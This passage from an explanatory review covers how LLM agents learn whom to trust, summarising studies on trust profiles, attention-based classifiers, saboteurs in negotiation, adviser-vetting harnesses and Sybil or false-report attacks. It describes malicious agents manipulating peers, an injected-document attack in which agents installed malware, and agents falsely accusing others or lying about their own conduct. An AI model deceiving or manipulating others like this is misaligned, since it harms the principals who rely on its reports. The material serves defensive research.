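| Qwen 3-4B | 98.9% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
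| Qwen 3-8B | 82.2% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

Profiles improved every model's accuracy, but accuracy fell when the trusted peer turned out to be wrong, which shows that the models were relying on the profiles. Gemini 3 Flash gained 11.1 points when the peer's good record held up and lost 22.2 when it didn't. By the threshold rule, *L* / (*G* + *L*), the profile helps it overall only if peers with good records stay reliable more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-5-mini gained 5.6 points and lost only 1.1, so its threshold is about 0.17. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini checks the trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge.

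To encourage such checking, they tested having the model work out its own answer before it reads its peers' answers. On GPQA, when every peer was wrong and gave only an answer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5 percent without history, 35.0 percent with a profile that named the most trustworthy peer, and 55.0 percent with both the profile and its own earlier answer. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57.5, 45.0 and 65.0 percent under the same three conditions. A purchasing agent could do the same by estimating a fair price for the pumps before it reads a trusted peer's tip.

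The gains were less consistent in a more natural version of the test, where the peers were a strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and three much smaller ones, all trying to answer correctly. When peers gave only their answers to GPQA questions, Qwen 3-4B improved from 42.5 to 70.0 percent with a profile, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5 to 85.0 percent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Gemini models had little to gain from a peer with the same knowledge.

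These comparisons use 90 test questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so Gemini 3 Flash's fall amounts to three questions. The paper's claim that Qwen 3-4B with profiles outperforms Qwen 3-30B without history is well supported by the adversarial MMLU-Pro test above, where the larger model scored 81.1 percent. On GPQA, the smaller model answered two more questions correctly than the larger one in the adversarial version and two fewer in the natural version.

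The adversarial test also made reliability easy to recognise, because one peer was always right and the others were always wrong. Two rounds of history worked nearly as well as five. Real senders differ less sharply. Over five independent tips, a sender that is right 60 percent of the time has about a one in five chance of matching or beating one that is right 90 percent of the time.

#### Grading the history without an answer key

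The transcripts showed what each peer had answered in earlier rounds but not which answers were correct. The models had to grade those answers themselves, so a model without enough knowledge of the earlier questions could not judge its peers' reliability well.

On MMLU-Pro, most models named the reliable peer more than 90 percent of the time. On the harder GPQA questions, the larger models did so 85 to 92.5 percent of the time, but Qwen 3-4B fell to about 50 percent and Qwen 3-8B to about 40 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent.

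Naming the wrong peer lowered accuracy. With answers only, Qwen 3-8B solved 75.0 percent of the new GPQA questions when it had named the reliable peer and 33.3 percent when it hadn't. Zhou and colleagues drew the old questions at random, so the new questions were probably not much harder in the second group. An agent that knows little about pumps would have the same difficulty with a file of old tips about pumps, unless the file also recorded which pumps had worked.

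### Recording suspicion in place of outcomes

An agent can also build a sender's track record by judging each message as it arrives. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes A-Trust, a system that does this using signals inside a language model. As a model reads, components called attention heads determine how much weight it gives to each part of the text. In the models the researchers examined, untrustworthy messages drew more attention than sound ones, and different faults activated different heads.

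They used these patterns to train six simple classifiers, one each for factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing. The system blocks a message if any classifier's score is too high, and stores the result under the sender's name. It removes an agent from the group when it has flagged more than 80 percent of that agent's messages over the last 20 tasks.

Depending on the attack and the task, the classifiers caught 77 to 90 percent of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7 to 10 percent of messages in normal operation. Despite these errors, using each agent's record led to the removal of every malicious agent and no honest ones. If an honest agent sends one message per task and one in ten is flagged at random, it has practically no chance of collecting 17 flags in 20 messages.

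Removing agents helped much more against some attacks than others. One attack altered messages to make the group refuse its task. On a set of general reasoning questions, it succeeded 90.3 percent of the time without a defence, 20.8 percent when the system only blocked messages, and 1.8 percent when the system also removed agents. Another attack spread misinformation, which raised the group's error rate from 34.3 to 74.6 percent. Blocking messages reduced the rate to 47.2 percent, and also removing agents reduced it to 45.3 percent.

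A-Trust gets no feedback on how a message turned out, so its records can be no better than its classifiers. The classifier for factual errors was the weakest. At its chosen setting, it caught 91 percent of false messages but also flagged 33 percent of sound ones. He and colleagues added a model with access to Google Search to check doubtful cases. A search may settle a question of history or science, but not whether a supplier will ship next month. A fraudulent offer that is clear, relevant and well written could leave the sender's record unharmed, while an honest supplier could be flagged repeatedly for poor English. He and colleagues discuss senders that behave well at first to escape detection, but they did not test any.

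### Storing experience in the model's weights

An agent could also learn from experience by changing its weights, the internal values that training adjusts. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CONSCIENTIA*, using a simplified map of New York City. In each round, 150 agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to talk them into passing billboards, which earned advertising revenue. The travellers didn't know which group any other agent belonged to.

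All the agents began as copies of Qwen3-4B. After each round, the researchers labelled behaviour as desirable or undesirable and trained the model to do more of the first and less of the second. They trained the persuaders too, so the travellers faced opponents that were also learning.

Over ten rounds, the share of travellers that reached their destination rose from 46.0 to 57.3 percent, though it fell twice. The share that passed a billboard started at 76.0 percent, fell to a low of 70.7 in the eighth round and returned to 76.0 in the tenth. The persuaders were also learning, so an unchanged rate could mean that both sides had improved.

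The travellers became only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. At first, they followed 11.8 percent of good suggestions from fellow travellers and 6.6 percent of suggestions to visit a billboard. By the tenth round, the figures were 16.5 and 7.3 percent, so they still ignored most help. In a later analysis of the logs, 84.6 percent of travellers that had at first rejected a malicious suggestion were later manipulated. Travellers that had contact with one persuader passed a billboard 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent for those that had contact with several. Longer journeys may explain part of this difference, since they bring more encounters and more billboards.

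Training of this kind teaches a general habit and doesn't record how particular senders have behaved. If one supplier cheats the purchasing agent, retraining might make the agent warier of all suppliers, including honest ones. A developer also can't read a supplier's record from the model's weights or correct it after a mistaken complaint. Both would be easy if the record were two counts in a database. A developer could combine the two methods by training the agent to use records kept in a database.

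### Outcomes the agent never sees

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew the truth. Zhou and colleagues chose which peer would be reliable and could reward the model for naming it, He and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled messages, and Sinha and colleagues' simulation recorded every visit to a billboard. A purchasing agent has to learn for itself how a tip turned out, and it will miss some of the harm bad tips cause.

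Suppose the agent counts a deal as good unless it notices a problem. If a share θ of the sender's tips are good and the agent notices harm with probability *q*, then in the long run

recorded share of good tips = 1 − *q*(1 − θ)

A sender whose tips are good 70 percent of the time should have a trust score of 0.7. But if the agent notices only a third of the bad tips, it records 90 percent of all tips as good. More dealings bring the score closer to 0.9 and narrow the beta distribution around it, so the agent becomes more confident in a wrong number.

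Some harms leave no sign that an agent would notice. When Lupinacci and colleagues attacked agents through retrieved documents, every model that installed the malicious software also answered the user's question correctly, so an agent that graded the document by the answer would have recorded a success. If the purchasing agent reveals the manufacturer's highest acceptable price to a peer, it may pay more in later negotiations without ever connecting the higher prices to the disclosure.

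An agent can reduce this problem by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of past deals. If it finds that three out of ten went badly, it has reason to distrust a record showing that 90 percent went well. Such audits cost money, and they reveal only harms that an inspection can find.

Other harms appear late. Suppose the agent has bought pumps on a peer's advice eight times and all eight deliveries arrived. If it counts them as good outcomes, its trust is 0.90. But if the peer claimed that the pumps would last five years and only two have run that long so far, the other six outcomes are unknown for that claim. Counting only the two known outcomes gives 3/4, or 0.75, which is too low to justify paying in advance. The agent should therefore record delivery and durability separately, and leave each outcome blank until it is known. Splitting the record leaves less evidence for each kind of claim.

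A bad outcome may not be the sender's fault. A pump may fail because someone installed it badly, and an agent may buy something on the advice of two peers who gave different reasons. If the agent blames every sender involved, it will trust honest ones less because of bad luck, but it learns nothing from the record if it blames none.

An agent usually doesn't find out whether the advice it turned down was good. If a stranger's first tip goes badly, the agent's trust in the stranger falls from 0.5 to 1/3. If the agent then declines all the stranger's later tips, the score stays at 1/3 even if those tips are good. The agent could ask witnesses how the declined tips turned out, or follow a tip on terms that limit the loss. When the manufacturer pays only after delivery and inspection, the threshold for following a tip is 0.17, so a trust of 1/3 is enough to place an order and find out whether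 the pumps are good.

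## Turning a trust estimate into a decision

A purchasing agent that trusts a supplier at 0.85 can use the threshold rule to decide what to do if it knows its possible gain and loss. But a language model given a trust score in its prompt may not apply such a rule. In experiments from 2026, agents often had good information about whom to trust but used it poorly.

### A negotiation with a hidden saboteur

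In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five agents negotiate 20 times, each time over a new project. In one game, a delivery company wants permits for freight hubs in Chicago and has to agree terms with the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They have to settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each party scores the options privately and has a minimum score below which it prefers no deal. The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes when four of the five accept it.

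The aviation board secretly wants every negotiation to fail. It can reject reasonable deals or push proposals that others will oppose, while giving public reasons that suit its supposed role. It can't block a deal alone, and every game had between 7 and 10 deals that all four honest parties could accept. After each game, the agents lose the transcript and keep only a private trust score for each of the other parties. Sarker and colleagues call this framework TASMAN, and they compared three ways of updating the scores:

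- **Beta formula.** The agent counts each party's acts of good and bad faith. A compromise that another party confirms is a good one, and a new, conflicting objection raised without explanation once the old one has been met is a bad one. Ordinary software then applies the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- **Rubric.** The agent calculates five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party helped to defeat a deal that failed by a single vote, and chooses how to weight them.
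- **Free-form.** The agent rates each party by whatever criteria it likes.

With the rubric and free-form methods, the new score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the rating for the latest game. A party that starts at 0.5 and gets the worst possible rating therefore falls only to 0.35.

The agents found the saboteur quickly. After five games in the main version, honest agents gave it the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best scoring method depended on the model. Over all 20 games, agents using free-form scoring found the saboteur about 98 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 75 to 89 percent with Grok 4.1 Fast. The rubric worked better with Grok than with Gemini, and the beta formula stayed above 89 percent with both.

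Ranking the saboteur last is easier than giving it an accurate trust score. The beta formula left its score between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value, and separated it from the others mainly by raising their scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. In one free-form version, Grok gave the saboteur an average score of 0.62. An agent that treated such a score as a probability would trust a party trying to wreck the deal slightly more than a stranger. Agents instructed to bargain hard often read constant rejection as a sign of reliability, while more accommodating agents read it as unwillingness to cooperate.

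### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues ran the negotiations without trust scores, with scores alone, and with scores plus guidance on how to use them. In the guidance, the researchers told agents that an acceptable deal from a trusted party was probably close to the best they would get, and that they should stop trying to win over a party whose vote was already lost. The ranges in the table cover the three scoring methods.

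| Model and honest parties | Deals with no scores | Deals with scores only | Deals with scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |

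The largest gain was 23 percentage points, for Grok with guidance. Scores alone never produced a statistically reliable improvement. Gemini's scores were usually more accurate than Grok's in the main version, but Gemini gained less from them, and guidance made little difference to it.

To separate the quality of the scores from their use, Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap:

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with the same scores under any instructions − its actual agreement rate

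Nobody can test every possible instruction, but if one improves results, the gap is at least as large as the improvement. The researchers took the scores that Grok had formed without guidance and replayed them to agents with guidance. With one hard bargainer and the beta formula, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66.0 percent, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Better use of the same scores would have prevented nearly half of the failed negotiations. When agents with guidance formed their own scores, agreement reached 68.5 percent, which is not reliably higher than 66.0. With two hard bargainers, the measured gap was only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

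Many negotiations failed by one vote. Once the saboteur rejects a deal, all four honest parties have to accept it for it to pass, so a single hard bargainer that holds out for better terms defeats it. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, around 90 percent of Gemini's failed games and up to 48 percent of Grok's were lost by one vote. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 percent of cases that its own vote would therefore decide the outcome.

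The instructions partly explain the size of the gap. Sarker and colleagues had told hard bargainers to reject deals that barely beat their minimum, unless they had strong evidence that the others would concede no more. The guidance gave them a reason to treat trust as that evidence. An agent without those instructions might have needed less guidance.

Guidance alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers kept the guidance but fixed every score at 0.5, the agreement rate was within 6 points of the rate without scores. In the version with one hard bargainer, random scores raised Grok's agreement rate by 10 points, though this could be chance. Real free-form scores raised it by another 13 points, which is less likely to be chance.

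The evidence comes mainly from these two older models, and there was only one saboteur. Versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini that reason before answering reached a deal about 95 percent of the time without any trust scores, so adding scores could raise that rate only slightly.

### The vigilance harness

TASMAN's guidance leaves the model to weigh the score for itself. Robinson and colleagues, whose frontier models followed advice that they could rate as harmful, instead wrote software that makes the rating part of the decision. Their vigilance harness makes three separate calls to the model at each step:

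1. One call reads the advice and extracts the action the adviser wants.
2. Another rates the outcome of that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
3. The third chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.

The separation keeps a persuasive argument away from the calls that judge and choose. The harness then updates *u*, its score for the adviser, which runs from 0 to 1. If *v* is the rating, the harness treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of such advice from a well-meaning adviser and (1 − *v*)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule gives

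*p* = (1 + *v*)*u* / [(1 + *v*)*u* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *u*)]

and the score moves part of the way towards *p*:

new *u* = *u* + *α*|*v*|(*p* − *u*)

The constant *α* sets the step size. Because the step also depends on |*v*|, a rating near zero hardly changes the score.

Suppose an adviser with a score of 0.5 recommends a supplier, and the model rates the purchase at −0.6. Then *p* is 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.5), or 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the new score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5), or 0.41.

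The harness compares this score, *u*, with *c*, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds at such tasks alone. It gives *c* points to the agent's own choice and *u* points to the advised action, then takes the action with the most points. If the two actions differ, it therefore follows the adviser only when *u* is greater than *c*. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time alone would keep its own choice of supplier, since 0.41 is less than 0.7.

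Robinson and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy. In the agent's instructions, they warned that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and told the agent to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct.

### The cost of suspicion

Both remedies raised success under malicious advice but lowered it under good advice. The harness raised it by 36.4 percentage points and lowered it by 17.2, while the warning raised it by 18.1 and lowered it by 15.6.

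| Condition | Success with malicious adviser | Success with honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No adviser at all | 71.2% | 71.2% |

Robinson and colleagues write that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice. Their averages don't support this, because good advice raised average success by 19.9 points without the harness and only 2.7 with it. An agent that ignored every adviser would have done almost as well as one with the harness under good advice, and better under malicious advice. If a share *q* of advisers are honest, average success is 66.9 + 7.0*q* with the harness and 30.6 + 60.5*q* with no safeguard. The harness is the best of the four options only when *q* is between about 0.61 and 0.68, and the warning is never the best. Below that range the agent should ignore all advisers, and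 above it the agent should trust them all.

The harness was clearly useful in one environment, code merging, although the averages do not show it. It succeeded there 63.3 percent of the time with a malicious adviser and 83.3 percent with an honest one, compared with 66.7 percent for the model alone. The harness was the best option there when between 17 and 60 percent of advisers were honest.

The update rule explains much of the difference between environments. With a starting score of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, a single piece of advice can only move the score to between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent with a competence of 0.7 therefore follows the advice over its own choice only if it rates the advised action above about 0.89. The models rated good code changes at 0.92 on average, but good shopping choices at only 0.65 and good web links at 0.05. The harness therefore rejected much good advice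 because the models rated it too low.

The estimate of competence matters for the same reason. With *c* set to 0.8, a single piece of advice can never override the agent's own choice, and in shopping and code merging the harness performed almost identically with honest and malicious advisers. With *c* set to 0.2, advice always overrides the agent's choice in these one-step tasks, and success was 100 percent with an honest adviser and zero with a malicious one. For their main results, the researchers set *c* to each model's measured success on the tasks, but a purchasing agent in a new market would have to guess its own competence.

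The harness also depends on the model's ability to judge an outcome. In Sokoban, where models were worse at recognising bad moves, the warning protected them better than the harness. The harness uses no feedback about how the advice turned out, so it can work with a stranger, but it can't detect when its ratings are wrong. It also uses more output tokens than the warning, but it records each rating, so a developer can see why the agent accepted or rejected the advice.

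### Overreacting to good evidence

An agent can change its behaviour in the right direction and still go too far. Chu and Huang could measure this because their 324 scenarios specify every cost and probability. Each scenario has three decisions, and the best action at each one minimises

expected cost now + average cost of the best decisions afterwards

In one scenario, an agent can delegate a job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that guarantees completion. The partner has a 0.7 probability of being good at this kind of job. A good partner succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a bad one 30 percent. If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good rises to 0.63/0.72, or 0.875. A software change then has a 40 percent chance of resetting the partner's ability at random, leaving it equally likely to be good or bad. This makes the record less informative and lowers the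 probability to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.725.

The partner's chance of success on the final job is then 0.735. Failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265, or 3.18. The backup costs 3.5, so the agent should delegate. If the first job had failed, the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. A job of a different kind in between should make no difference, whether it succeeds or fails.

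Chu and Huang then gave models pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action for both histories in only 31. In one pair, it was cheapest to keep a partner on its ordinary contract after a success and move it to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to the evidence but paid for too much protection both times, choosing the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

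Better probabilities did not reliably fix such errors. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each possible partner state, so the models didn't have to estimate trust. Of the 59 decisions the researchers could compare for GPT-6 Luna, the model corrected four and got wrong three that had been right. Of the 46 for Claude Haiku 4.5, it corrected six and got wrong five that had been right. Most decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement, but the new errors fit TASMAN's finding that an accurate score doesn't ensure a good choice.

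The scenarios last only three steps, and each model played each one only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

### When to check first

Following and ignoring are often both worse than finding out more. In the terms of the threshold rule, a check that always reveals the truth lets the agent follow only good advice, which is worth *tG* (trust times gain) on average before the fee. Without the check, the agent would earn either nothing or *tG* − (1 − *t*)*L*, whichever is larger. The most it should pay is therefore

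value of a perfect check = the smaller of *tG* and (1 − *t*)*L*

For the pumps, with a gain of $10,000 and a loss of $40,000, this value peaks at $8,000 when trust equals the threshold of 0.8. The table shows the average result, in thousands of dollars, if an inspection costs $1,500.

| Trust | Ignore | Follow | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −35.0 | −0.5 | Ignore |
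| 0.60 | 0 | −10.0 | 4.5 | Check |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | Check |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | Check |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.4 | Follow |

A real inspection makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 90 percent of good offers and catches half of the bad ones. At a trust of 0.6, a pass raises trust to 0.54/0.74, or about 0.73, which is below the 0.8 the agent needs to accept. The agent would decline whatever the inspection found, so the inspection is worth nothing. It becomes useful only if it catches more than about two thirds of bad offers.

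Models often pay for useless checks. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 15 of the 17 scenarios where Chu and Huang offered no test that could lower later costs, even if it were free. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake and skipped 8 of 42 worthwhile tests. Telling an agent to verify more would make it skip fewer worthwhile tests but run more useless ones.

Checking claims can also let an agent keep the accurate parts of a bad sender's message. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes a system that checks each sentence for factual errors and scores how suspicious each agent is by adding up its errors. The system corrects suspicious agents' false claims and keeps their accurate ones. A purchasing agent could similarly keep a dubious adviser's correct list of pump models and discard its false claim about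 their lifespan. This works only for claims the system can check, so it would not help with a prediction about delivery.

### When to ask the principal

The agent can also put a question to its principal. This costs the principal's time and is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to be better than the agent's own judgement. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that store their users' preferences, adds asking to the choice between accepting and rejecting. If a wrong decision costs 1, a question costs *κ* and the answer is wrong with probability *ζ*, then asking and acting on the answer costs

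*κ* + *ζ*

on average. The agent should ask when its own chance of error is higher than this. If a question costs 0.05 and one answer in twenty is wrong, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. *CAPTURE* presents this as a mathematical result and not as evidence about how accurate people's answers are.

The accuracy of the answer depends on what the agent asks. The manufacturer can say with authority whether it has approved a payment, but it may know no more than the agent about whether an unfamiliar supplier will deliver. If asked about the supplier, it could answer with a guess that still carries the principal's authority.

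The decision also depends on the stakes and the chance to correct a mistake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort it demands of the user. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that asking beforehand is less valuable when the user may be able to correct the action afterwards. A purchasing agent could therefore draft an order without asking, but should ask before making an advance payment that it can't recover.

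Timing also affects how much a question disrupts the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that people need time to recover from an interruption. These works mostly concern unclear requests from honest users. They justify asking as a general policy but do not measure how well it protects an agent from malicious senders.

### When to run a small trial

An agent can use a small trial order to learn whether a supplier is good. Suppose the purchasing agent puts the probability that the new supplier is good at 0.6 and can order a tenth of the pumps first. The trial gains $1,000 if the supplier is good and loses $4,000 if it is bad, for an average loss of $1,000. If the trial succeeds, the agent orders the rest and gains another $9,000, which adds 0.6 × $9,000, or $5,400, to the average. The whole plan therefore gains $4,400 on average, while ignoring the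 offer gains nothing and ordering everything at once loses $10,000 on average.

Some models don't account for the value of learning about a partner. Chu and Huang identified 15 scenarios in which the agent should accept a slightly higher cost at first to gain this information. In one, the agent could reserve the routes that two advisers had recommended, at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one adviser lowered the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681 because it revealed whether that adviser was good, while reserving both routes revealed only whether at least one had worked.

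GPT-5.6 Sol made the better first choice in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Yet in seven related scenarios that sold the same kind of information as an audit, Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time. It would pay for information that had an explicit price, but it usually didn't plan its ordinary work to gain information. A developer could help by listing a trial order as a separate option and stating what the agent would learn from it.

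The pump calculation assumes that the offer stays open and that a bad supplier would fail the trial, but a fraudulent supplier may deliberately pass it.

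## How senders game a trust record

A trust record is useful to a purchasing agent only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour. But once senders know that a good record brings in orders, the record is worth money. A fraudster can earn a good record and then exploit it, escape a bad one by changing names, arrange false reports, or alter the agent's stored data.

### Good behaviour followed by betrayal

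*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver deciding whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Because an enemy would also claim to be a friend, a sender can become credible only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend until exploiting the receiver's trust becomes worthwhile.

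For example, a fraudulent adviser might have to choose between stealing a $40,000 payment today and giving good advice for a 60 percent chance of stealing $100,000 next quarter. Waiting is worth $60,000 on average, so the adviser stays honest for now. If it expects no larger order, it steals the $40,000. The manufacturer benefits from the good advice until the theft. Sobel's theory explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that senders in such models typically build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust.

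The beta formula scores a sender by its counts of good and bad tips. It assumes that each tip has the same chance of being good, so it is poorly suited to a sender whose reliability changes. In the example below, a good tip gains $10,000, a bad one loses $40,000, and the agent follows a tip only when its trust in the sender is above 0.8. The agent can see how tips turned out even if it didn't follow them.

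| Tips | Trust before each tip | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, good | 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 | Observes | $0 |
| 5 to 8, good | 0.83, 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 | Follows | +$40,000 |
| 9, bad | 0.90 | Follows | −$40,000 |
| 10, bad | 0.82 | Follows | −$40,000 |
| 11 | 0.75 | Declines | $0 |

The manufacturer ends up $40,000 worse off. The sender can steal twice because the first bad tip does not lower the agent's trust enough to stop it from following the second. A more patient sender can steal more times. After 40 good tips, the agent would follow ten bad ones in a row, and the sender would take $400,000. The manufacturer would still lose only $40,000 overall, because it would have gained $360,000 from the good tips it followed.

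Forgetting old outcomes helps against both senders. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the agent stops trusting the sender after one bad tip in the first case and breaks even. In the second case, it stops after two and finishes $280,000 ahead. However, the agent also forgets bad tips, so in the first case three more good tips would bring trust back above 0.8, and the sender could steal again.

#### Counting betrayals for more

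A bad tip loses the agent four times as much as a good one gains, so the agent might record each bad tip as four bad outcomes. In the first case, trust then falls from 0.90 to 9/14, or 0.64, after one bad tip. The agent stops acting on the sender's tips and breaks even, and the sender needs 12 more good tips to regain its trust.

The weighting also penalizes honest senders for their mistakes. A sender whose tips are good 90 percent of the time earns the manufacturer an average of $5,000 a tip (0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $40,000). But its weighted score would eventually settle near 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 0.69, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the agent would turn it away. That threshold already accounts for the size of the loss, so the weighting counts the loss twice.

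#### Limiting the stakes

The agent could instead limit every advance payment to a quarter of the usual order. The manufacturer would then gain $10,000 and lose $20,000 on the same ten tips, for a net loss of $10,000. The sender would take only $20,000 in return for eight good tips, so the fraud would be profitable only if each good tip cost less than $2,500 to find, compared with $10,000 without the limit. But the limit would also reduce what the manufacturer gains from honest senders. If one gave 100 good tips, the manufacturer would gain $240,000 from following the last 96, instead of $960,000.

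A sender can also build its record on small orders and then betray the agent on a large one. Eight good tips on orders a hundredth of the usual size raise trust to 0.90 if each counts in full. If the agent weights each outcome by the money at stake, the eight together count as 0.08 of a good tip, and trust rises to 1.08/2.08, or 0.52. But with this weighting, an honest supplier that sells only small parts would need more than 300 successful orders before the agent trusted it with a full-sized one.

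#### Advisers who care too much about their reputation

Raising the penalty for a bad reputation can make honest advice less informative. *Political Correctness*, an economic model of advice, considers a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is an ill-conceived policy. A racist adviser would also oppose it, so she risks being thought racist if she says what she thinks. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information in equilibrium. Similarly, an honest adviser on the marketplace could avoid recommending the more expensive pump, even when it is better, because an adviser on commission would recommend it too.

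### New names and multiple names

A sender with a bad record can return under a new name. If the agent counts each bad tip four times, a sender that gives one bad tip after eight good ones needs 12 more good tips to regain the agent's trust, while a new sender needs only four. The heavier penalty therefore works only if senders can't easily change names.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies communities in which people can easily discard their identities. It finds that newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have established a record. If communities trusted newcomers immediately, anyone could cheat and start again under a new identity.

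In the pump market, an agent could start strangers at 0.2 instead of 0.5 by using (*r* + 0.4) / (*r* + *s* + 2), where *r* and *s* are the numbers of good and bad outcomes. A sender then needs seven good tips instead of four to pass 0.8, so a fraudster must supply three more genuine tips under each new name. The manufacturer also ignores three more good tips from every honest newcomer, which costs it $30,000 per newcomer.

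The marketplace could instead require a deposit that a sender forfeits if it cheats. A deposit of more than $40,000 would make it unprofitable to steal one payment under each name. An honest supplier would get its deposit back, but a small one might not be able to afford it. Someone would also have to decide whether a failed delivery was fraud.

A sender can also use several names at once. Douceur (2002) called this a Sybil attack and argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can't prevent it under realistic conditions. If a fraudster uses ten names to report one good dealing each with a supplier, and the agent counts every report in full, its trust in the supplier rises from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.92. Authentication doesn't solve this, because the fraudster can sign each name's report with a different valid key.

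An authority could issue only one identity to each company, but one owner can register several companies, so the authority would have to check who owns each one. Without such an authority, the agent could count all reports from unfamiliar names as a single report. Ten invented witnesses would then raise trust only to 2/3, but so would ten honest newcomers who had each dealt with the supplier.

### False reports about others

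Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether self-interested agents can learn from gossip whom to help. In each round of their main game, one agent could give up 1 unit so that another received 5. The two never met again, so the giver could not expect the recipient to return the favour. The recipient then sent everyone a message about the giver, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues call this system ALIGN.

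One study tested eight models, each in groups of nine agents that all used the same model. Without gossip, agents using six of the models never gave anything. With gossip, agents gave in 60 to 100 percent of rounds. In these games, the agents believed that play would continue indefinitely. When they knew that it would end after 36 rounds, agents using five of the models gave nothing even with gossip. The risk of bad reports restrains a sender only if it expects to need its reputation later, so it does little to deter a fraudster who plans to leave the market.

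Some agents sent false reports without being told to. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised another that had given nothing for cooperating. A Qwen3-235B agent accused a generous agent of giving nothing and advised others not to help it. Cooperation was still common in most groups, so a few false messages did not necessarily ruin the system, but they could seriously harm a falsely accused agent.

#### Collusion and false self-reports

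Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that gave nothing, praised each other and falsely criticised the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that capable agents compared the public reports with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

This comparison shows that the attackers usually did worse than their victims, but not how much the attacks reduced the victims' earnings. Measuring that would require comparing the victims' earnings with those in a game without attackers. The test also had only two colluding agents. On a marketplace where one company can register hundreds of names, false reports might outnumber honest ones.

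In another version, givers could also report on their own behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in reasoning mode always gave and always told the truth. Qwen3-235B agents never gave, and only 36 percent of their reports were truthful. One of them reasoned that nobody had a record yet in the first round, so others would be unsure whom to believe. It kept its unit and claimed to have given it away.

The Qwen agents earned nothing, while the DeepSeek agents earned as much as the game allowed. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that lying is short-sighted. But each group used a single model, so the result shows that a group of liars does badly, and a single liar among trusting agents might still do well.

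#### Defences against false reports

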